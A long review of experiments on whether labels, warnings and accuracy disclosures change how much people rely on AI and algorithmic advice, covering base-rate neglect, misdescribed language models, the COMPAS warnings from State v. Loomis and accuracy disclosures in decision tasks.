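In *The Base Rate Fallacy Reconsidered* (1996), Jonathan Koehler argued that psychologists had overstated how much people neglect base rates. He said people usually give them some weight, and that how much depends on the task and on how they learn the figures. The cab results partly support him. Only 36% of Bar-Hillel's 52 participants gave exactly the witness's accuracy, 80%, as their answer, although this share reached 70% in some variations. People readily use base rates when they have nothing else to go on, but many drop them when they have a claim about the particular case, as anyone reading an AI's output does.

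Koehler also doubted that the textbook answer is always the right standard, because real situations rarely come with a single obvious base rate. Bar-Hillel similarly argued that someone who knew the proportion of blue cabs in the part of town where the accident happened could reasonably use that figure instead of the citywide one. A doctor may likewise depart from her clinic's 2% because her patient has symptoms that most patients don't. A researcher who scored her against the 2% would count good judgement as base-rate neglect. Experiments on labels can avoid this by giving participants one base rate and no other information about the case.

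Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) objected to posing the questions in percentages. They found that many more people answer correctly when given counts, which they called natural frequencies. In this form, the cab problem concerns 100 cabs, of which 15 are green and 85 are blue. The witness would call 12 of the green cabs and 17 of the blue cabs green. Of those 29 cabs, 12 are actually green, or 41%. The counts already include the base rate, so people don't have to account for it separately.

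This is the most useful finding here for anyone designing a notice. "Of every 116 patients this program flags, 18 have the disease" reflects both the base rate and the program's errors, and a doctor can use it without knowing Bayes' rule. But a developer can only write such a sentence after testing the program on patients like the doctor's, and programs without those tests are the most likely to be called experimental. Even without the tests, the clinic could still give the base rate as a count, such as "20 of every 1,000 patients have the disease."

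### What people expect of computers

The sources in these experiments were mostly people, and participants may have different ideas about how a computer handles evidence. One study that tested this began from Gary Wells's 1992 finding about a case in which a bus killed a woman's dog. Some participants learned that a witness with 80% accuracy had identified a Blue Company bus, and others that the company ran 80% of the buses in the area. Both groups thought it about equally likely that a blue bus was responsible, but 67% of those told about the witness would have found against the company, compared with 8% of those given the base rate. People can evidently accept what a base rate implies and still refuse to act on it, so an experiment on labels should record decisions as well as probability estimates.

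English, Denison and Friedman (2022), in *Expectations of how machines use individuating information and base-rates*, asked 2,664 Americans in six experiments to predict how a human judge and a computer judge would decide similar cases. In the version closest to the original, the gap for the human judge was much smaller: 62% predicted a verdict against the company when the evidence came from the witness, and 44% when it was the base rate. They had expected people to think that a computer would treat the two kinds of evidence alike, but in the first four experiments participants predicted that both judges would favour the witness.

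The fifth experiment, with 707 people, did support it. Participants rated how likely each judge was to act, on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated the human judge 0.53 points more likely to act on a witness than on a base rate, but the difference for the computer was not significant. This experiment used only text, whereas the earlier ones had shown cartoon-like pictures of the judges. The sixth experiment, with 935 people, therefore compared the two formats. With text alone, participants again expected the computer to treat both kinds of evidence alike. With pictures, they rated it 0.47 points more likely to act on the witness. English and colleagues suspect that the pictures made the computer seem more like a character in a story. If so, an AI tool with a name and a face could create different expectations from one that shows only a number.

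Participants in all six experiments also expected the computer to act on the available evidence more readily than the human would. In the second experiment, they rated the computer's likelihood of convicting at 5.30 out of 7 and the human judge's at 4.61. English and colleagues suggest that people may think computers cannot feel doubt.

These two beliefs could have opposite effects on someone using an AI tool. If she thinks a computer takes proper account of base rates, she may assume that its answer already allows for how rare the disease is and see no need to adjust it herself. If she thinks computers reach conclusions on thin evidence, she may already be wary of its flags, and a label would add little to what she believes. English and colleagues measured predictions about a judge's verdict and did not ask anyone to use a computer's advice, so their results can't show which belief matters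 more. A researcher testing a label could find out by asking participants what information they think the AI has used.

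## Experiments that describe the system as weaker or unfinished

No known experiment has randomly assigned some users of an AI tool to see the label "experimental", "beta", "prototype", "research preview" or "under development", and measured whether they followed its advice less than other users did. Researchers have tested many other cues to AI error, and the table in Blanchard and colleagues includes disclaimers, cited sources, highlighted passages, explanations and training in how to write prompts. A test of a status label may have been published in a journal that few AI researchers read, or run inside a company that has not published the result.

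The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers described a system as weaker, older, broken or still learning. Most measured people's opinions of the system, and very few measured what people did when it disagreed with other evidence. The warning that Wisconsin requires on criminal risk scores is worded more like a status label, but it concerns how well tested the tool is, so it belongs with the experiments in the next section.

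### A robot that had broken down

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a study by Georgia Tech engineers, came close to testing how a status notice affects behaviour, though with a robot instead of an advice program. Participants first did an ordinary task with a guide robot. The researchers then set off fire alarms and released artificial smoke, and each participant chose whether to follow the robot's directions. TechRadar's *In an emergency, humans are too trusting of robots* reports that 42 volunteers took part, and that people followed the robot even after it had proved unreliable and after some of them had heard that it had broken down. Paul Robinette says in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* that his team expected some people to trust the robot, but not "100 percent".

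"Broken down" is a much stronger notice than "experimental", so this result is discouraging for labels. But only some of the 42 volunteers heard it, far too few to show that it made no difference. The smoke and alarms also gave people a reason to act quickly on whatever guidance they had. And people may have thought the robot had been repaired, since it was moving and giving directions again, and that the notice no longer applied.

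People don't always forgive robots so easily. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015), in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, report that in their earlier experiments a single mistake could cause a large loss of trust. They used a simulated office evacuation to test whether a robot could regain trust by apologising, promising to do better or giving people more reasons to trust it, and concluded that the timing of the attempt was key. A label on a program's first screen is poorly timed by this standard, since the user may read it weeks before the decision it is supposed to affect.

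### The same model described as better or worse than it was

The most detailed recent evidence comes from Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*. They gave 162 people in the United States one of six language models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. Participants saw a landing page that gave a model's name, release year and knowledge cutoff date, scored it from 1 to 4 for reasoning, speed and creativity, and compared it with the rest of its family. A third of the participants saw an accurate page, a third saw the page of a stronger model, and a third saw the page of a weaker one. For example, someone using GPT-3.5 might read that it was GPT-5.

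Participants had to pass a three-question check on the page before continuing. This removes the simplest explanation for a label having no effect, which is that people don't notice it. The table shows how participants rated the model before using it.

| Description of the model | Usefulness and ease of use (1–5) | Intelligence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Better than it was | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Accurate | 4.05 | 5.33 |
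| Worse than it was | 3.96 | 4.79 |

The gaps between the top and bottom rows are 0.43 and 0.66 standard deviations, which psychologists would call moderate. Compared with an accurate description, the unflattering one lowered the intelligence rating by 0.54 points, whereas the flattering one raised it by only 0.13. With 54 people in each row, the difference between these two effects is uncertain, but people were clearly willing to believe that a model was weak.

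According to one sentence in the paper's description of the procedure, participants gave these first ratings before they saw the landing page. If so, the page could not have caused the gap. The sentence is probably a mistake, since the rest of the paper treats the ratings as a response to the page, but the researchers should correct it.

Participants then used the model for three tasks: trying to reproduce a target picture, drafting a message applying for a sales job, and inventing funny phrases to fit sets of letters. Afterwards, those who had read a flattering description lowered their ratings and those who had read an unflattering one raised theirs, which narrowed the gap between the groups. Morabito and colleagues report that the gap did not fully close, but their main text gives no statistical test of the remaining difference.

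The remaining gap is more striking than it looks because people who read an unflattering description were using stronger models on average. The weakest model in a family can't be described as worse than it is, since there is no weaker model's page to show, and the strongest can't be described as better. If people who read an unflattering description had judged only by what they saw, their final ratings should have been the higher ones.

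Ratings changed most when the model had exceeded or fallen short of people's expectations, and when people had become more or less confident in working with it. The quality of what they produced did not measurably predict the change. A company that compared satisfaction scores with and without a beta label would therefore have trouble interpreting them, because the label could change the scores by changing what users expected.

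The description also had no measurable effect on the quality of the work, which GPT-5 scored against a list of criteria. Quality rose by 0.44 standard deviations with each step up in the model's real strength. It rose by 0.14 with each step up in how flattering the description was, which could easily be chance (p = 0.276). That p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.1 to 0.4, so the experiment can't rule out a sizeable effect. Human raters agreed only modestly with GPT-5 and with each other, and noisy scores make real effects harder to detect.

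Even a firm finding of no effect on quality would not apply to the doctor with the flagged patient. Morabito and colleagues point out that a model drafting a message produces the draft whether or not the user trusts it. In an experiment on advice, the user settles the answer by accepting or rejecting the advice, so a change in trust can directly change how often she is right.

### Copying the model's wording

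One result from the same experiment is closer to a measure of reliance. On the acronym task, the researchers measured how closely each submission matched the most similar message from the model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.32 for people who had read a flattering description of the model and 0.17 for those who had read an unflattering one (p = 0.001). People who thought they had a weak model also sent fewer and longer messages, and more of those messages built on what the model had already suggested. They seem to have contributed more to the work themselves, which is roughly what a developer might hope for from an "experimental" label.

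There are several reasons to be careful with this result:

- People who had read the flattering description were using weaker models on average, so part of the difference may come from the models. Only nine people had each combination of model and description, which leaves little data for separating the two.
- The researchers recorded 17 measures of behaviour on each of three tasks, as well as this one, and did not correct their p-values for the number of comparisons. A p-value of 0.001 would survive a correction for 17 comparisons but narrowly fail one for 51.
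- The acronym task always came last and was also the most open-ended. The effect may have needed time to build up, or it may appear only when the user's own ideas matter. In the job application task, submissions stayed very close to the model's draft whatever people had read.

A funny acronym has no right answer either, so we can't tell whether the people who copied more relied on the model too much. They had no base rate or measurement to weigh against its suggestions. The result suggests that a description can change how much of a model's output people use, but it can't show whether they would give contrary evidence more weight.

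An older model is also different from an unfinished one. GPT-3.5 was a finished product, and participants read on the landing page that stronger models existed and how it compared with them. The label "experimental" doesn't rank a model against others, and a developer may well apply it to the newest and strongest model in the family. A user who takes the label to mean "newest and strongest" could expect more from the tool.

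A lower rating doesn't guarantee lower reliance. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links the claims in an AI's answers to evidence in research papers. The interface lowered people's stated trust by 0.44 standard deviations, about as much as the gap in usefulness ratings above, but their reliance did not change significantly. The test had only 26 participants, so it could have missed a real change. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found a similar result for warnings about flattering chatbots.

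### Earlier experiments on expectations

Designers of AI products have often worried that people expect too much, are disappointed and give up on a useful tool. *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett, 2019) studied an assistant that picked out meeting requests from emails and was right only half the time. Preparing people for its mistakes made them more willing to accept it. Telling users about a system's faults can therefore increase its use. This would be a good outcome if users also checked the system's suggestions, but we can't tell from acceptance ratings whether they did.

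In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues had 260 people chat with a hidden person posing as an AI agent. Some participants read a metaphor for the agent that suggested low competence, such as a toddler, and others read one that suggested expertise. After the chat, people thought better of the agent if its metaphor had suggested low competence. In a separate study, potential users were more drawn to agents that sounded competent.

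This appears to conflict with Morabito and colleagues, whose participants still thought less of a model after using it if they had read that it was weak. The size of the surprise may explain the difference. Someone who expects a system to talk like a toddler is likely to be impressed when it talks like an adult, while the difference between two language models is harder to notice in a short session. If so, a modest label would raise users' opinion of an excellent tool but do lasting harm to their opinion of one that is only slightly better than they expected. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

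Other experiments suggest that people may not believe negative descriptions. Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) told people that the same mental health chatbot was caring, manipulative or without motives. People told that it was caring rated it as more trustworthy and effective, but many of those told that it was manipulative didn't believe it. Calling a system "experimental", though, is a claim about its competence rather than its motives. Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023) noted that the experiment covered a single interaction, so the effect may change once people use a system every day.

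Kloft and colleagues (2024) tested descriptions of competence more directly, in a paper on the placebo effect of AI. Participants had to tell letters apart on a screen. The researchers said that an AI would adapt the screen either to improve their performance or to worsen it, but there was no AI. Participants expected to do better with the supposed AI whichever description they heard, and a second study confirmed that the negative description did not lower their expectations. If people assume that anything called AI will help them, labelling a system "experimental" may not easily change that belief.

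In the 2026 experiment, by contrast, an unflattering description lowered expectations. This may be because it ranked the model below others shown on the same page, which gave participants something specific to believe. A status label could also compare the tool with something familiar, for instance by stating that it makes more mistakes than the program the clinic uses now. But a developer would need test results to write that, and the label would then be closer to an accuracy disclosure.

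### Labels that praise a system

Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, tested approving labels rather than cautionary ones such as "experimental". The 478 participants read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI, then judged three stories about systems that help with planning a journey, parking and steering. The choice of word made no measurable difference to whom they blamed or how confident they would feel about driving with the system. Average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.42 for "trustworthy" and 3.50 for "reliable".

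"Trustworthy" raised ratings of how easy the technology would be to use and how benevolent it was. These were two of 13 comparisons, and with that many independent comparisons there is about a 49% chance of at least one false positive. Both words are also favourable, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of critical labels.

Certification seems to have a larger effect. In the three studies in *Beyond Black Boxes*, a simple label certifying an AI system as trustworthy increased people's trust in it and their stated intention to use it. Users learn from a certificate that somebody has checked the system, which they could not otherwise know. An "experimental" label means that the checking is incomplete, which many users may already assume about a new AI product. The two labels could therefore differ in the size of their effects as well as the direction.

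### Systems that are still learning

People often describe unfinished AI systems as "still learning", and this description could increase reliance. Many people assume that an algorithm that makes a mistake will keep making it. *How to overcome algorithm aversion* (Reich, Kaju and Maglio, 2022) found that people think algorithms are less able to learn than humans are, and that correcting this belief makes algorithms more attractive. It also describes an earlier experiment by Berger and colleagues (2021), in which participants imagined working at a call centre and forecast the number of calls. Participants were more likely to rely on an algorithm when they had watched it improve.

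In one of Reich and colleagues' experiments, 300 people chose whether a psychologist or an algorithm should assess someone's personality, with the chance of a $1 bonus for choosing the accurate assessment. When they knew nothing about the algorithm's record, 26.7% chose it. This rose to 50.5% when they read that it was right 80% of the time, and to 66.3% when they read that its accuracy had been 60% over its first three months, 70% over its first six months and 80% over its first year.

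Reich and colleagues attribute the last increase to evidence of learning, but there is a simpler reason to prefer the improving algorithm. Its average accuracy was 60% over the first three months, 70% over the first six and 80% over the year. If it made the same number of assessments every month, it must have been right 80% of the time in months four to six and 90% of the time in the last six months. By the end, it was therefore more accurate than an algorithm with a steady 80%, so it was sensible to choose it more often.

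The difference would also matter to a doctor. The clinic's program was right about 90% of ill patients and 90% of healthy ones, so a flag raised a patient's chance of disease from 2% to 15.5%. If both figures were 80%, a flag would raise it only to 7.5%. A doctor who knows that the program has improved from 80% to 90% should rely on it more than its average accuracy for the year would justify.

Another of their experiments avoids most of this problem. Participants said whether they would prefer an art curator or an algorithm to choose a picture for them, on a scale from 0 for the curator to 100 for the algorithm. Some read that 65% of the algorithm's past choices had sold over two years. Others read that the figure had risen from 55% to 60% and then to 65%, a record that is no better at the end and worse on average. The second group still favoured the algorithm more than the first did, at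 47.7 compared with 41.0, although both groups leaned towards the curator. The effect was about the same whether or not participants had a chance of receiving the picture. People may reasonably have expected the improvement to continue, but they also seem to have found the improvement itself appealing.

The experiment closest to testing a label changed only the algorithm's name. Reich and colleagues showed 200 people a piece of art and asked whether they wanted to estimate its quality themselves or leave this to an algorithm. When the algorithm was called an "algorithm", 43.6% chose it, compared with 66.7% when it was called a "machine learning algorithm". Participants had no information about its accuracy in either case.

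It isn't clear that this happened because people expected the algorithm to learn from its mistakes. "Machine learning" also sounds more advanced than "algorithm", and the experiment did not separate the two explanations. In an online dating experiment, participants trusted a "machine learning algorithm" more than a "traditional analytical algorithm" with the same success rate, but Reich and colleagues acknowledge that "traditional" may have made the second one sound outdated. Participants in the art experiment also chose before they saw any estimate, so they never had to decide what to do when the algorithm disagreed with their own impression of the picture.

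No participants in these experiments read that the algorithm was unfinished. "Experimental" and "still learning" can describe the same program, but "experimental" draws attention to its present faults, while "still learning" draws attention to future improvement. Only the present faults affect whether today's flag is correct, so a doctor who relies more on the program because it will be better next year is making a mistake, unless its record shows that it has already improved.

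Warning users that a system makes mistakes may also help it keep their trust when it makes one. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), the researchers told participants that their AI was right 85% of the time but might occasionally miss images that look easy to a person. They did this so that participants would not lose trust in the AI after one bad recommendation. Every participant received the notice, so the experiment can't show whether it worked. If it did, an "experimental" label might have the same effect, because users who expect errors may treat each one as normal and give less weight to one kind of contrary evidence, the tool's own past errors.

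## Experiments that disclose how well tested or accurate the tool is

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges may use COMPAS, a computer tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, only if its score comes with written cautions. One of these, which is very close to an "experimental" label, is that nobody has completed a validation study of the tool on people in Wisconsin. The court expected the cautions to help judges decide how much weight to give the score. Researchers have since tested whether such warnings change people's decisions.

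### The warning in State v. Loomis

Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two less serious charges. COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to produce three risk scores from one to ten, and it rated Loomis high risk on all three. The sentencing judge mentioned this when he ruled out probation. Loomis appealed, partly because the company behind COMPAS treats its method as a trade secret, so he couldn't check the scores' accuracy. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but required five cautions on any report that gives a sentencing judge a COMPAS score.

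| Caution | Does it concern how well tested the tool is? |
|---|---|
| The company has relied on trade secrecy to withhold how it calculates the scores | Only indirectly, since secrecy makes outside testing harder |
| The scores come from group data, so they identify high-risk groups and not particular high-risk individuals | No |
| Some studies have raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk | Partly, since it reports doubts about one kind of error |
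| The tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment | Yes |
| The developers designed the tool for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing | Partly, since judges are using it for a new purpose |

Only the caution about Wisconsin clearly describes the tool as unvalidated and in need of continued monitoring. The court wanted this caution to be easy to remove or replace after a validation study, much as a British online service drops its beta banner after passing an assessment. But judges read it alongside four other cautions, so an effect of the whole notice could come from any of the five.

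The caution about group data could even encourage base-rate neglect. A base rate is the best starting point for estimating an individual's risk, even though it comes from a group and doesn't show which individual has the disease or will commit another crime. A judge who concluded that group statistics don't apply to individuals would give too little weight to both the score and the base rate.

The notice gives judges reasons to doubt COMPAS but no accuracy figure, so a judge who reads only the notice doesn't learn how much doubt is reasonable. The court did discuss several studies that had measured the tool's accuracy. One in New York found that it had "satisfactory predictive accuracy". In 2007, researchers in California declined to recommend it for use on individuals. A 2010 study there concluded that it was reliable, but that its scale for violent crime fell short of the usual standard.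 The state's lawyers cited a summary that rated its predictive validity as moderate, with scores between 0.50 and 0.73. On the usual scale for such scores, 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

Wisconsin's Department of Corrections tells its staff that it expects them to disagree with COMPAS in about 10% of cases, because of circumstances the tool doesn't take into account. This figure doesn't show them which cases to override, but it would give a manager reason to investigate if staff never disagreed with the score, or disagreed half the time.

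The report on Loomis already carried a caution from the department that risk scores were not intended to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone went to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless urged the judge to use the score when choosing a sentence, and the judge listed risk assessment tools among his reasons for ruling out probation. The judge later said he would have given the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted that he had given it little or no weight. He may be right, but people are often poor judges of what influenced them. One case can't settle the question, because nobody can observe the sentence he would have given without the score.

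Critics doubted from the start that written cautions would be enough. *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks* (2016), a news item from the American privacy group EPIC, quotes law professor Danielle Citron's warning that "human beings have a tendency to rely on automated decisions". The court cited no test of whether its cautions would counteract this tendency.

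### The warning tested on people with jury experience

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) ran such a test in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*. Their 878 participants were members of the American public with jury experience. Participants considered fifty past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. In the main version, they first decided without the machine's prediction and then saw it.

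The court's warnings changed participants' estimates of how likely defendants were to reoffend, and their confidence in those estimates. The warnings did not change whether participants granted bail, or make them better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend. Plain-language versions of the warnings produced essentially the same results, so legal wording doesn't explain the lack of effect. Adding that the machine's predictions had low accuracy made no difference either.

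A warning can change a user's estimate without changing the decision, even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 40% chance of reoffending, then sees a high-risk score. If she believes the tool is right 80% of the time, both for people who reoffend and for people who don't, the likelihood ratio is 4 and her estimate should rise to 73%. If a warning convinces her that the tool is right only 65% of the time, the ratio is 1.86 and her estimate should rise only to 55%. A judge who refuses bail whenever the risk is above 50% would refuse it in both cases.

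This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because fifty varied cases would normally include some in which a modest change in the estimate would change the decision. Participants may also have based bail decisions partly on other factors, such as the seriousness of the alleged crime, and a warning about the tool's accuracy is no reason to reconsider those. Whatever the reason, a researcher who had asked only for risk estimates would have concluded that the warnings worked.

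The warnings may also have had no effect because participants didn't want to change a decision they had already made. Engel and Grgić-Hlača tested this with a version that showed people the machine's prediction before they made any decision. The warnings still had no effect on bail decisions. Including more defendants who had committed violent crimes made no difference either, whether the machine predicted crime in general or violent crime in particular.

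The researchers then gave participants feedback on their answers and paid them for being right. This had a small, weakly significant effect. When the researchers also used strong graphical warnings, participants became significantly less likely to follow the advice, but they followed it less when it was closer to the truth. This result is worse than that of the invented label in the first section, which reduced reliance on right and wrong advice equally.

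One plausible reason is that a strong warning encourages people to trust their own judgement, which does most harm when that judgement is wrong and the tool could have corrected it. However, only one of several versions of the experiment produced a significant result, and that could be due to chance. The result needs repeating before anyone concludes that prominent warnings generally backfire.

Another experiment on COMPAS had a similar design but tested a much narrower warning. The researchers recruited 225 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and asked them to predict whether 40 real defendants from Florida would reoffend. People who saw only a description of each defendant were right 54.2% of the time, compared with 51.0% for those who also saw the COMPAS score and 53.5% for those who saw the score with a disclaimer. Neither the score nor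 the disclaimer made a significant difference.

The disclaimer contained only the caution about minority offenders, so participants had no warning that the tool was unvalidated. When the researchers asked people how they had used the scores, nobody mentioned the disclaimer. Accuracy is also a poor measure of whether the disclaimer reduced reliance. Although COMPAS itself was right 65% of the time, its scores hadn't made people more accurate, so a disclaimer could have weakened the scores' influence without affecting accuracy.

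A follow-up found that the scores did influence people. The researchers gave one group scores that were three points too low and another group scores that were three points too high, within the limits of the scale. For the same defendants, the first group's own risk ratings averaged 3.88 and the second group's averaged 5.96. Neither group saw a disclaimer. Showing one to half of each group would have tested the warning much better, because the researchers could then have measured whether it narrowed the gap.

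### Whether judges would react differently

No known experiment has tested the Loomis warning on judges. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) points out that participants in online studies differ from experts partly because they make predictions rather than real decisions, but it defends such studies as a way to find general patterns in how people work with algorithms. That defense seems reasonable for questions such as whether people notice a warning, but less so when a judge's position gives her reasons to act that a volunteer doesn't have.

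Evidence from real courts suggests that protecting one's reputation is one of these reasons. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not others. Recommendations of leniency increased lenient decisions by 50% in marginal cases. Albright argues that if a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, she can point to the recommendation, so the mistake harms her reputation less.

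If this is right, a warning might affect judges more than lay people, because a score that the state's highest court has called unvalidated gives them less protection from criticism. But the warning could also make judges more comfortable using the score, since they can say they considered the warning. Online participants have no reputation at stake, so their behaviour can't show which effect would be larger.

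Wisconsin judges must also explain which factors other than COMPAS independently support a sentence. This requirement could do more than the warnings, because a judge has to find other evidence and state it in public. But she might see the score first and then look for reasons that agree with it. The experiments on lay people tested the warnings without this requirement, so they can't show whether the combination works.

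Legal training doesn't seem to protect people from the influence of numbers. In an experiment by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), legal professionals threw a pair of rigged dice before choosing a sentence for shoplifting. The average sentence was five months after a low throw and eight months after a high one. Judges also see the same notice on report after report, and may stop reading it. These are reasons to doubt that the warning would work much better in court than in the experiments. A direct test is practical, since researchers have already run a field experiment with a different risk score in Dane County, Wisconsin.

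### Telling people how often the AI is right

Accuracy disclosures have had clearer effects on decisions. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) gave 545 Americans transcripts from the 1950s television game show *To Tell the Truth*. In each transcript, three contestants claimed to be the same person and only one was telling the truth, so a random guess would be right a third of the time. Participants guessed who was telling the truth in each of five transcripts, then saw an AI's guesses and could keep their own or switch. They earned a $3 bonus if their final guess on a randomly chosen transcript was right.

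Depending on the group, the AI was right on one, two or three of the five transcripts. About half the participants learned the AI's score before deciding whether to switch. For example, some read that the AI had identified the real person in one of the five sets, "which is equal to a 20% accuracy rate". The rest learned only that an AI had made the guesses.

| AI's accuracy | Switched without the figure | Switched with the figure | Final accuracy without the figure | Final accuracy with the figure |
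|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | 26% | 25% |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | 38% | 44% |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | 48% | 46% |

The switching rates are shares of all transcripts, including those where the participant already agreed with the AI, so they are lower than the switch fraction from the first section, which counts only disagreements. People relied on all three AIs to about the same extent without the figure. When given the figure, they switched significantly less often to the two weaker AIs, but their reliance on the best one did not measurably change.

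Among participants who used the weakest AI, those who didn't know its accuracy did worse after using it than on their own first guesses, falling five percentage points from about 31% to 26%. Those who knew its accuracy started at about 25% and stayed there. The difference in starting accuracy was not statistically significant. Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that disclosure protected people from a bad adviser. It prevented a fall in accuracy, but the informed group still finished no more accurate than the other group.

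The evidence that disclosure helps is somewhat stronger for the middle adviser. Participants' final accuracy was 44% when they were told how accurate the adviser was and 38% when they weren't, but their first guesses already differed by about two points. With the best adviser, people improved on their first guesses by about ten points whether or not they knew its accuracy.

People who knew that the AI was right 20% of the time should have changed their behaviour more than they did. When such an AI picks one of three contestants, the chance that this contestant is the real one falls from 33% to 20%, and the chance for each of the others rises to 40%. The AI's choice was therefore evidence against that contestant, which makes the AI anti-reliable in the sense described earlier. Someone with no other information should never switch to the AI's guess, yet people who knew its accuracy still did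 so on 14% of transcripts. People who had picked the same contestant as the AI should have considered changing to another, but the experiment didn't allow this.

The three advisers were all the same system, based on the language model GPT-4. It was right on 56% of a larger set of 132 transcripts, and the researchers made a "weak" adviser by selecting mostly transcripts it had got wrong. People also found these difficult, and their first guesses were right only 28% of the time. This makes comparisons between the advisers less clear, but it doesn't affect comparisons between people who did and didn't see the accuracy figure for the same adviser.

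### Why a number may work where a caution does not

Participants in the lie-detection experiment expected the AI to be right on about three of the five transcripts, or 60%, whichever adviser they had. This fits the results well, since a disclosed accuracy of 60% matched what most people expected, while 20% and 40% were lower than they expected. Among people who didn't see the figure, those who expected the AI to be more accurate were more likely to switch to its guesses.

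A general caution can't correct an overestimate in this way, because it is consistent with almost any level of accuracy short of perfection. The caution that nobody has validated COMPAS in Wisconsin gives a judge more information, but she still has to guess whether the tool is a little less accurate than she thought or close to useless.

Users deciding whether to follow the AI also need to compare its accuracy with their own. In the groups with the best AI, participants were about 60% confident in their first guesses, but only about 37% of those guesses were right. An AI that is 20% or 40% accurate looks clearly worse to people who think they are right 60% of the time. Participants switched less often when they were more confident in their own guess, and more often when a transcript seemed difficult. The effect of disclosure remained after the researchers allowed for both factors.

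This comparison may explain why telling people about COMPAS's low accuracy had no effect on bail decisions in Engel and Grgić-Hlača's experiment. In the experiment with online workers, COMPAS was right 65% of the time, which is low for a tool that helps send people to prison but better than the 54.2% for people who didn't see its scores. A participant who understood this would have had little reason to rely on the tool less. Disclosing low accuracy should reduce reliance only if the accuracy is lower than the user expected, and the reduction should be largest when the user also has a better alternative.

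The explanation is incomplete, because people didn't respond in proportion to their mistake. They had overestimated the weakest AI by about 40 percentage points and the middle one by about 20, but disclosing the accuracy figure reduced switching by eight points for the weakest and seven for the middle one. People may have taken both figures to mean that the AI was poor, without thinking much about how poor. The wording of the figure could matter too, since "20% wrong" and "80% correct", which Vicente and Matute tested, draw attention to different parts of the same fact.

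Asking people to think about an AI's accuracy may itself change how they use its guesses. Bhattacharya and colleagues recruited 30 more people for each version of the experiment and asked them to estimate the AI's accuracy before they saw its guesses, with a $1.50 reward for a correct answer. Their estimates were again about 60%, but making the estimate first significantly changed how often people switched to the weakest AI's guesses. A developer with no reliable accuracy figure could try asking users how often they think the tool is right, though users who can't check their estimates may become more attached to them.

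Disclosing a tool's accuracy can also increase reliance if people expected the tool to be less accurate. The lie-detection experiment didn't test this, because no adviser in it was more accurate than participants expected. But in the personality-assessment experiment by Reich and colleagues, people chose the algorithm more often once they knew its accuracy. So replacing the label "experimental" with the tool's actual accuracy may not make users more cautious.

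### Choosing between several tools

People can use an accuracy figure to choose a tool as well as to decide whether to follow its advice. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated market for AI systems. Some of the systems were "lemons", the economists' term for poor products that buyers can't tell from good ones. Participants did three kinds of task, including spotting fake hotel reviews. In each of ten rounds, they could make the decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten AI systems.

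Each system had an accuracy score and a data quality score. The data quality score represented how well the system would work on new cases. Some participants saw neither score, some saw only the accuracy score, and others saw both in a market where low-quality systems were common. The data quality score is similar to the information missing from COMPAS, since a tool can do well on a national sample and still do badly in Wisconsin. The accuracy score alone is more like a figure a developer would advertise.

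People who saw neither score delegated too little when there were few lemons and too much when there were many, and they improved only slightly over the ten rounds. This counts against the idea that vague warnings are enough because users will learn the rest from experience.

Showing the accuracy score alone did not change how often people delegated, but it helped them choose better systems, enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems ("lemons"). When lemons were most common, the benefit was smaller and participants became worse at interpreting the score. An incomplete figure can therefore be useful, but it seems to help least in those markets, even though people need it most there.

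People who saw both scores avoided the lemons, but they delegated only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. They earned about 20% less than they would have by delegating everything, so knowing exactly how good a system was did not make them use it enough. Erlei and colleagues suggest that a dislike of risk may be one reason.

These results are less encouraging for someone with only one tool. A doctor whose clinic has bought a single program can't use its accuracy score to pick a better one. She can only decide whether to rely on it, and the accuracy score did not change how often participants delegated to the AI. Participants also decided before seeing the AI's answer, so they never had to weigh an output against contrary evidence. The lie-detection experiment is closer to her situation, because participants knew where the AI disagreed with them.

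### Stated and observed accuracy

Users can also learn how accurate a tool is by watching it work, and what they see may conflict with the developer's figure. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) had participants predict the results of speed dates with help from a model. The researchers varied both the model's stated accuracy, supposedly measured on earlier test data, and its accuracy on the cases participants saw.

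The model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed both affected how often they changed their predictions to match the model's and how much they said they trusted it. The effect of the stated accuracy also depended on the observed accuracy. This is sensible, because people observe the model's accuracy on their own cases, while the stated figure comes from someone else's.

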